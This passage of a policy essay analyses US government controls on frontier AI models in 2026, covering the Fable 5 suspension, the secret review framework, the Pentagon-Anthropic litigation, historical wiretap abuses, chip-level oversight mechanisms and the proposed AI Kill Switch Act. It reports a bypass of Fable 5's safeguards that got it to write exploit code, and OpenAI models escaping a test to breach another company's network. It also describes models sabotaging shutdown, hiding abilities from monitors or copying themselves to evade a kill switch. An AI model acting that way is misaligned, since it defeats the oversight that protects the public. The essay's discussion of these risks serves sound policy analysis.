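The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the report had alarmed the government and that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems.

Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic called the finding narrow and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not mention any earlier request to pause in the statement or in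 its longer account of 30 June.

In the second account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested older models on the same material. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

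If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, although it named the models, which made the claim easy to check. It also reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That would be useful evidence because the same department issued the order, but it comes from Anthropic rather than a published CAISI report.

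Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a drawback for users, but a modest one if the bypass was as dangerous as officials feared.

### The access list and the settlement

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that an annex to the letter named the partners. About 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to GovConWire, the department did not disclose the number of organisations or explain how it had chosen them.

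On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. His stated reasons were Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

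An order about two models, prompted by one reported bypass, led to an agreement about future models. Anthropic may well have wanted to do most of what it agreed to anyway. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and its own list of commitments included earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. But Anthropic still faced the threat of a second shutdown, and the standard that would trigger one was not public.

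The agreement also creates a risk of capture, because a government that tests models on a developer's computers and alongside its engineers depends on that developer for some of its information.

### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited access to it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of companies at around 20.

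Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI complied throughout but publicly objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users and developers.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats GPT-5.6 as proof that the voluntary review is voluntary in name only. OpenAI's announcement and Altman's memo establish that the government was approving access. It is an inference, though a fairly strong one, that OpenAI did not dare refuse, because two weeks earlier the government had forced OpenAI's closest competitor to withdraw a product. OpenAI might also have agreed for its own reasons, since it had spent several weeks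 strengthening the model's protections and was helping to design the review process.

The lists of who gets early access may matter more than the delays. A security firm with early access can find its clients' weaknesses before competitors can, and a bank can repair its systems before criminals get a comparable model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls this "industrial policy without accountability" and warns that small companies, researchers and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which one party's national committee gets a new model before an election and the other doesn't. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to notice because officials published neither the members nor the criteria.

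### The framework nobody could photograph

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework for voluntary review. On 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that Trump's order had classified the test process but not the framework. An official replied that the details being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Forlini (2026) reported that the government would share them only with companies that might choose to take part.

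The public's information about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. According to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. Government reviewers must keep models in secure environments and log who uses them. Various officials conduct the review, and no single office is in charge. Companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework.

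The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release is the only chance to catch a problem. But the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so excluding them weakens security less than it first appears.

At the August meeting, the White House did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. By September, companies were largely working from memory, according to a third Axios *Scoop* (2026). One person said the government's definition of a covered model was, in effect, that companies would know one when they were making it. A company can't plan a release around that definition or prove that officials who dislike it have stretched the definition to cover its model.

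The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Such an incident had already happened in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. Congress had not passed a law on reporting such incidents, and the state laws did not cover this one. The administration's newer Super Intelligence Force deals with incident reporting but has no power to make rules, so it cannot by itself replace the unpublished terms with binding public ones.

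Administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause deprived outsiders of a source of evidence. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reported pause on 30 June. He supported the NSA's role but argued that published findings help other researchers, and gave CAISI's work on the security flaws of Chinese models as an example (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

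Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing exactly what the NSA tests would help developers train models to pass, and publishing details of a bypass would help attackers. But De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades combined public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. The government could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review while keeping the test questions secret.

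### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Much of the suspicion about the June order comes from an earlier dispute. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, on terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

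Hegseth went further than a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms and buys elsewhere. On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems. In an April court brief published by TechNet (2026), trade associations argued that the security grounds were a pretext, that the real disagreement was over contract terms, and that the department had skipped the process the law requires.

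Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under a 2018 supply-chain law while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Permanently blocked the parallel designation as unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process |
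| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

MeriTalk reports that the California judge, Rita Lin, left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She objected to punishing Anthropic for what it had said. But Anthropic's victory brought little practical relief because the other designation remained in force.

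The majority in Washington held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger to the department. Almost any developer that updates its models has that ability, so the same reasoning could apply to a supplier that has no dispute with the government. CCIA, a technology trade group, complains of this uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

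On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

One judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic. An appeals court found that a very similar decision, made by the same official at the same time, was within his authority. Both rulings can stand because the courts examined different laws. Neither court ruled on the Commerce Department's June order.

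### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order is public and applies only to the government's own purchases. Companies can still sell different models to other customers, but a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so a purchasing rule can affect what everyone gets.

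The Center for American Progress fears that officials could go further and secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote after the June settlement that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He probably meant security. No public evidence shows that anyone asked Anthropic or OpenAI to change how their models discuss politics, but such a request would be easiest to make in an unpublished review with undefined standards.

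### Emergency, improvisation or misuse?

Critics and defenders of the June controls agree on more than their headlines suggest:

| Source | Main claim | Concession or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | Secret approvals amount to licensing, which a president could use against enemies | The action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and a president may need a temporary power to restrict models |
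| Just Security | Private letters are normal, but one this broad is unprecedented | It reports speculation that the government targeted Anthropic without endorsing it |
| Anthropic | The bypass was narrow, and other models could do the same things | The government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process |
| OpenAI | The government should not routinely control who gets access | OpenAI complied with the request |
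| The administration | A reported bypass threatened national security, and Anthropic had refused to pause | It published neither the evidence nor the standard it applied |

There is a good case that this was an emergency. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic rates above those of "all but the most skilled human security experts". On 12 June officials had a report that somebody had bypassed those safeguards, and they could not know how much more the method might unlock. A regulator in that position would reasonably want a pause while testers found out.

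The order didn't fit that emergency very well. Mythos 5 had never had Fable's full safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners, so a way round Fable's safeguards was no new reason to take Mythos away from those partners. Officials also said the government had to harden its own systems first, which would explain restricting both models. The timing is consistent with this reason, because Trump's order gave agencies until 2 July for several defensive tasks. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's commitments and did not mention the state of the government's defences.

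The government's handling of these releases looks more like improvisation. Sacks gave yet another account of what would end the restriction, writing that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and wanted Fable back on sale "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). The first letter barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models just when the company needed to repair them, and the government took two weeks to exempt those employees. Commerce sent the order to Anthropic, while two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. A Semafor columnist argued that even the secret framework concealed very little, because the government had not yet worked out a real process.

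The department's spokesman defended the result, telling Fortune (2026) that "in just two weeks" officials had worked to keep America's lead while "safeguarding our security". Two weeks is fast for a government agency, but it is a long time for a hospital or bank whose supplier has disappeared without warning.

Misuse is harder to establish. The evidence for it is that Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, in which a judge later found retaliation, and that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic reported that the model could do what had alarmed officials. OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, received a request and kept about 20 customers, while Anthropic lost two products overnight.

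Each of these facts has another possible explanation. Anthropic's models were already on the market, which left officials less time to negotiate, and OpenAI agreed to what it was asked. If officials did ask Anthropic to pause and it refused, an order was the natural next step. The report that led to these events came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and lost them too. The government also restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, and a campaign against Anthropic alone would presumably have left OpenAI free to take Anthropic's customers.

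The public evidence suggests that officials were most likely improvising in a hurry in June, in response to a real concern. It doesn't rule out that hostility to Anthropic made them quicker to use their strongest tool. The secrecy since August is much harder to excuse. An agency surprised on a Friday afternoon can't be expected to have rules ready, but the White House had two months to write the framework and then chose not to publish it.

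Improvised control can also do lasting damage even when officials have no bad motive. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators warned that customers who can't predict when an American model will disappear may turn to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price is weak evidence of what customers will do, but some European lawmakers raised a similar concern, calling the US government's power over the models a "kill switch". Later officials, who may have worse motives, could also use the same improvised power.

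### The records that would settle it

Much of the disagreement is about documents that the government has or should have. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for many of them in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). The members asked when officials first raised their concerns, whether officials had requested a voluntary pause, and whether they had tested other models against the same standard. In their nine questions of 3 August, the senators also asked about appeals and about any changes to models that officials had requested, formally or informally.

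| Documented | Inferred | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The government learned of Amazon's report before Lutnick sent the order | The report was the real reason, or only an excuse | Dated messages among officials from before the release until 12 June |
| An unnamed official says Anthropic refused to pause | Officials tried a milder measure first | The request and Anthropic's reply |
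| GPT-5.5 remained on sale | Officials held Anthropic to a stricter standard | CAISI's and the NSA's results for comparable models |
| Officials approved about 100 users for Mythos 5 and about 20 for GPT-5.6 | They favoured friends or excluded critics | The criteria and the names of everyone considered, including those refused |
| Anthropic made security commitments | Officials also asked for other favours | The full agreement and a log of every change officials requested |

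The messages matter most. If the Pentagon dispute came up in Commerce's discussions before anyone there had read Amazon's report, the case for misuse would be strong, even if the bypass later proved serious. If the first message was an alarmed note from a technical expert and nobody mentioned the dispute, the case would mostly fail. Some of these records contain details that would help attackers, but a congressional committee or a judge can read them in private. Even if some of the important conversations were by telephone, officials should be able to produce the test results, which would at least show whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models the government left alone.

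## How insiders and intruders use access built for oversight

Some of the records that would settle the argument over Fable 5 describe how to get around a model's safeguards, so a foreign intelligence service would want them too. It would also want most of the access that a country builds for its overseers. That access has to cover every customer, model and chip, because officials can't know in advance which will matter. It has to work quickly in an emergency, which leaves little time for a second opinion. During an investigation, it often has to stay hidden from its targets, who would otherwise be most likely to notice misuse.

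The risk of abuse grows with the number of people who have access, even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose 200 people can use a system, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of abusing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 18 per cent in a year (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and 86 per cent over ten years. With 20 users, it is about 2 per cent in a year and 18 per cent over ten years. Under these assumptions, cutting the number of users by a factor of ten reduces the risk about as much as choosing people who are ten times as trustworthy, and it is probably easier.

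### The wiretap on the Greek prime minister

Phone networks contain a wiretapping function because courts sometimes order taps. In Greece, an officer gets a warrant and takes it to the phone company, whose staff set up the tap. From August 2004 until March 2005, someone used this function at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, to tap about 100 phones without a warrant. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and some peace activists.

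Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, pieced the story together from parliamentary testimony and company documents. The tapping function had arrived in early 2003 as part of a software upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson. Ericsson also sold a separate program that staff would use to request taps. It kept a list of the requests, which an auditor could compare with the taps actually running. Vodafone had not bought this program, so it could tap phones without the usual record of who had asked for a tap. Even with that record, an audit might have missed the intruders' taps because they hid their work carefully.

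The taps were discovered by accident. In January 2005 the intruders updated their software and unintentionally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson reported the unauthorised software on 4 March.

Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. Its chief executive ordered the software's removal on 8 March, which almost certainly warned the intruders before anyone could trace the phones they were listening on. In July an upgrade erased the access logs on two servers, and the company had kept no backups. It also destroyed one site's visitors' books on schedule, during the investigation. It had reported the taps to the prime minister's office rather than directly to the independent privacy authority, which fined it €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis warn that scapegoating the operator encourages companies to hide the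 next intrusion. Their concern is fair, but Vodafone's handling of the evidence deserved some penalty.

Bellovin (2007) concluded in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* that logging and process matter a great deal. An AI regulator would need to keep its logs where neither its own staff nor the companies it oversees could erase them.

No court has established who did it. Help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier, but Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an insider. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) gives a different explanation, from an unnamed former US intelligence official. (The title refers to a Vodafone engineer who died the day after the removal order and whose part in the affair, if any, is unknown.) The official said that the Greek government let the NSA install taps to help protect the 2004 Olympics, and that the agency promised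 to remove them afterwards. By this account, the NSA left the taps in place and later used them to spy on Greek officials, without telling the American ambassador or the CIA's station chief.

The timing fits this account fairly well, since the intruders installed the software in the days before the opening ceremony. They were still extending the operation in late October, two months after the Games closed, when they added the software to a fourth exchange. But the account depends heavily on one anonymous source, and the NSA's former leaders would not discuss it. Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official, William Basil, in February 2015. Statewatch's *Greece* reports that a Greek prosecutor later proposed putting him on trial, but his whereabouts were unknown.

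If the official is right, the Greek government itself gave access to the people who later listened to its prime minister. It had agreed to temporary access for a good reason and apparently could not check that it had ended.

### Salt Typhoon

In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required phone companies to design their equipment so that police could carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Spinellis recounts in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze saw the Greek affair as evidence that such built-in wiretapping functions become inviting targets.

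In 2024 American officials discovered that hackers working for the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several US phone companies. Schneier's *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025) cites reports that they entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and reached the systems these companies use to answer government requests for customer data. According to a joint statement by the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied some of the information law enforcement had requested under court orders. JED's *Cybersecurity expert warns of government vulnerabilities following Salt Typhoon attack* (2025) reports that those affected included senior members of both presidential campaigns.

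Information about court-ordered surveillance can show a foreign spy agency which of its people the FBI has noticed. It isn't publicly known how much of this the hackers learned, and the FBI declined to say whether they had reached classified material, according to ASIS International.

Blaze told a House committee in April 2025 that the 1994 law had made the hack possible, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. This is only partly convincing, because phone companies keep call records for billing and calls usually cross the middle of a network unencrypted, so hackers that deep inside could have taken both without any wiretap law. But the law did create the systems that handled the court orders. It also gives governments a reason to resist end-to-end encryption, the best protection for calls, because it makes legal wiretaps very difficult.

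In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had reached at least 200 American organisations and about 80 countries, far more than earlier findings had suggested. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission had ruled that the 1994 law obliges phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. That November, under new leadership, it voted two to one to withdraw the ruling, calling it unlawful and ineffective and citing the companies' voluntary improvements. American phone companies must still build in the wiretapping function, but their duty to protect the network around it is now less clear.

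In written testimony that Muffett quotes, Blaze proposed rigorous security testing that continues as equipment changes, and wiretapping functions that stay off until somebody needs them. Either might have helped in Athens, where an upgrade included the wiretapping function before Vodafone had ordered the software to manage it. The second proposal would suit AI well, because a testing office could have access to a developer's systems only during a test instead of keeping a permanent connection.

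### Weapons inspectors and spies in Iraq

Intruders in Greece and the United States broke into systems built for the police. In Iraq, a government used an inspection body it was supposed to be helping.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Its inspectors had the right to go anywhere, install cameras and demand documents. Many were experts on loan from governments, including the American government. Iraq was hiding parts of its programmes, so the commission also needed intelligence. From 1996 it used listening equipment to learn how Iraqi security units moved material before inspections.

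In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing US government employees and documents, reported that American intelligence had listened to the Iraqi military for about three years without the commission's knowledge. According to the report, it used eavesdropping equipment hidden in the system that relayed pictures from the commission's cameras. US officials had already acknowledged giving the commission intelligence help, but said the purpose was to find weapons, not to undermine the Iraqi government.

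For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and people who had dismissed the charge as an excuse now had to admit it was partly true. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq never let the commission return. A year later the UN Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. His inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, so the UN had almost no inspectors there for nearly four years.

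Spying explains only part of this. Iraq had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports appeared, and it had plenty to hide in the commission's early years. But the spying made it harder for honest inspectors to insist that they wanted only to find weapons.

An AI testing body could lose credibility in the same way. The NSA's director sets the threshold for the American review of new models. The agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it would benefit from learning about a software flaw before anyone repairs it. There is no public evidence that it has misused the review, but a foreign customer might reasonably ask whether a flaw found during safety testing goes to the people who fix software or to those who exploit it. The government could reduce this suspicion by giving the testing to staff outside the intelligence agencies and restricting what they may pass on.

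### What organisations get wrong about insiders

Mainly to help protect nuclear material, the scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan studied how trusted people had betrayed high-security organisations. Their *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) lists ten mistakes, starting with the belief that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations.

Many organisations also plan for only a single traitor. In 1984 two bodyguards of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, worked together to kill her. A rule that two people must be present, or must approve an action, fails if both agree to break it, so the choice of those two people matters as much as the rule.

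Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on background checks, because these cover only a person's past. An employee may become a threat later because of debt, blackmail or a grievance. Colleagues often see the signs and do nothing. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had told a colleague about his own paranoid thoughts, yet he kept his access to anthrax for years afterwards. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt, but failing to act on the warning signs was a mistake whether or not he sent the letters.

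They also warn against assuming that staff follow security rules, and against watching only for malice. People under pressure to finish a job take shortcuts, and even an honest shortcut can create a gap that someone else exploits. The FBI's improper searches under Section 702 show how much can go wrong without malice.

An AI oversight office would be prone to several of these mistakes. It would probably have only a few specialists, who know each other from the same companies and have to finish tests within weeks. A manager would be reluctant to suspend the only person who understands the biological tests. AI tools could help by flagging unusual use of the files, unless someone had secretly trained them to serve another party.

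Bunn and Sagan selected cases in which an insider did serious damage, so their guide can't be used to estimate how often insiders turn against their employers or how many attempts ordinary precautions have stopped. It is better evidence of how defences fail. An office should therefore limit what any one employee can access and plan for what it will do when somebody copies the files anyway.

### Chips that answer to a regulator

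A regulator could avoid some of this by involving fewer people and moving more of the oversight into hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to build reporting and restriction into AI chips and the equipment that connects them. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop and describes research proposals, not a finished system.

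| Mechanism | What it would report or restrict | How somebody might misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed activity reports | How much computing a chip has done and possibly what kind | Telling a competitor that a large training run has started |
| Cluster checks | How many chips are working together, with a possible limit | Holding a disfavoured company to a smaller limit |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Finding a military or secret data centre |
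| Offline licences | How much work a chip may do before it needs a new licence | Stopping a company by failing to renew |

The reports would carry a cryptographic signature, made with a secret key inside the chip, so that a regulator could tell they were genuine. A location check would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away. Timing its replies to several servers in known places narrows down its position. The estimate is less precise when the signal takes an indirect route through the internet.

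Offline licensing gives the overseer the most power. A licence would unlock a set amount of computing, after which the chip would slow down or stop until the owner got another licence. An official could close a data centre by delaying the next licence, without issuing an order or giving a reason, and the company might have nothing to challenge in court.

O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use chip controls to watch and control the public more than safety requires. Even an honest agency would attract attackers, they warn, who could steal what the chips report or use the restrictions to disrupt lawful work. Fear of leaks could also push developers to work faster and less carefully. But they point out that authoritarian governments already have other tools, such as internet censorship, so it is unclear how much chip controls would add.

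The paper cites the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in the 1990s to encrypt voice messages while leaving a back door (a built-in means of entry) for the government. Privacy objections and weaknesses in the technology kept the chip from wide use.

Its proposed protections mostly narrow the access:

- Regulators would monitor only large systems of advanced chips, and perhaps only where a catastrophe is possible.
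- A protected area of the chip would let an auditor test a model without being able to copy its weights.
- The owner would know about and consent to each disclosure.
- The chip could enforce a rule itself, so that it needn't send information to anyone.
- Designers would publish how the mechanism works.
- Laws would limit who may see the information, with whistleblower protection and at least yearly reviews.

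The paper also suggests that several countries should have to approve any update to the mechanisms.

Owner consent is probably the most valuable of these protections. The Greek taps lasted seven months partly because the phone company didn't know about them. Consent is less useful if a company must give it to use its chips, but the company would at least know what it was disclosing.

Enforcing rules on the chip itself protects owners' privacy but limits their freedom. A chip that never reports to the regulator can still refuse to work, and whoever sets the rules decides what every owner may do. The rules also have to change as AI changes, so somebody needs the power to update the chips, and that power could matter more than the original rules. Designers of existing security components mostly wanted to protect a chip's owner from outsiders, but a regulator would also need protection against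 the owner. Requiring offline licences on the strength of this research would be premature. Location checks are a better place to start because they are simpler and reveal less.

### Nvidia's alleged back doors

Even a proposal for such controls can damage trust. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed to meet American export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

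In a post of 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished such a switch from a phone's tracking or remote-wipe feature, which the owner chooses to use.

The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, and China had a reason to make the claim because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia had a reason to deny it because it wanted to keep selling in China. Customers can't easily inspect a chip's billions of transistors to find out who is right. The legislators' proposal made the accusation plausible even though nobody had adopted it.

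The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and members of both parties introduced in the House. It would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that chips had gone somewhere unauthorised. The bill is meant to catch smuggling, and a location check doesn't require a remote shutdown. But under the bill, officials would also study further security mechanisms for chips, so Chinese customers could reasonably wonder what would come next. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025, and was still debating stricter chip controls in early December 2026.

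In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help show where customers' chips were. It said the software could only read information from the chips and could not shut them down. This is close to the consent-based reporting that O'Gara and colleagues favour. A smuggler won't install the software, but a regulator could require it as a condition of sale and treat a missing report as a reason to inspect.

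### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is the most direct American proposal for a shutdown power. It would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

| Point | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that offer others a model whose development used over $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
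| Trigger | A "covered incident" outside structured testing |
| Who issues the order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA |
| Who must be consulted | The Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions |
| Court review | The federal appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days |

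There are four kinds of covered incident:

1. The model, or somebody else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The model does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
3. The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
4. The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

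Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary could order anything from suspending one account to shutting the model down, provided the response was proportionate. The company would then have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn its users and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal.

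The bill's sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they argue that no law requires developers to keep a working means of intervention. They add that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June, so the government needs clear authority and a clear process. They cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but such a general question doesn't measure support for the powers in this bill.

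The argument about process is good, given how officials improvised in June. Under the bill, the Secretary would at least have to identify an incident and account to Congress for the order.

Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill might not have covered the events that prompted it. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, that breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers incidents outside testing and models offered to other people. The Secretary might argue that the test ended when the models escaped. The June bypass of Fable 5's safeguards isn't clearly covered either, unless helping an attacker counts as pursuing a goal that Anthropic did not intend.

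That last reading shows how a political leader could misuse the act. Models often do things their developers did not intend, and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario doesn't require any harm. A Secretary who disliked one developer could find an incident at that company and ignore similar ones elsewhere. The Secretary would have to consult the other two officials, but they could not block the order, and the president can dismiss all three. A court could enforce the proportionality requirement, but it has no deadline for its decision. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill also sets no expiry date for an order.

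Two less prominent provisions also give the Secretary a lot of discretion. The Secretary would redefine the covered companies and models every year, based on any factor the Secretary considers relevant. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user the Secretary identifies as a risk, including a risk of breaking the company's own terms of service. A formal order would still require a covered incident, but an official could phone a developer without one and press it to cut off a newspaper or an opposition campaign.

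Incident reports would describe how models evade control, and insiders who read them could sell the details. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws, which keeps it from attackers but also makes it harder for outsiders to notice favouritism. Companies would have to act on orders "as soon as practicable" and would face large fines for delay, but the bill doesn't set out how they should check that an order is genuine. Somebody who took over an official's account might therefore cause a shutdown before anyone questioned the order. Requiring companies to confirm each order through a second, independent channel would add only minutes.

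The shutdown function itself adds less risk than the Greek wiretapping function did, because developers that run models on their own servers can already switch those models off, as Anthropic did in June. The function may also be unreliable, since a capable model could try to copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch, as Semafor noted.

A shutdown would also affect everyone who depends on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) discusses the danger to businesses without a backup. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider backup systems and the disruption of critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but an order can take effect without a working backup in place.

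At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took office in January.

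## Dividing authority so that no one person or office can misuse it

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one Secretary could order a model shut down, and the two officials the Secretary must consult could not prevent it. Congress could instead give the power to a five-person board that could use it only when three members agree. The number of independent approvals needed is called the quorum.

### How much a quorum helps

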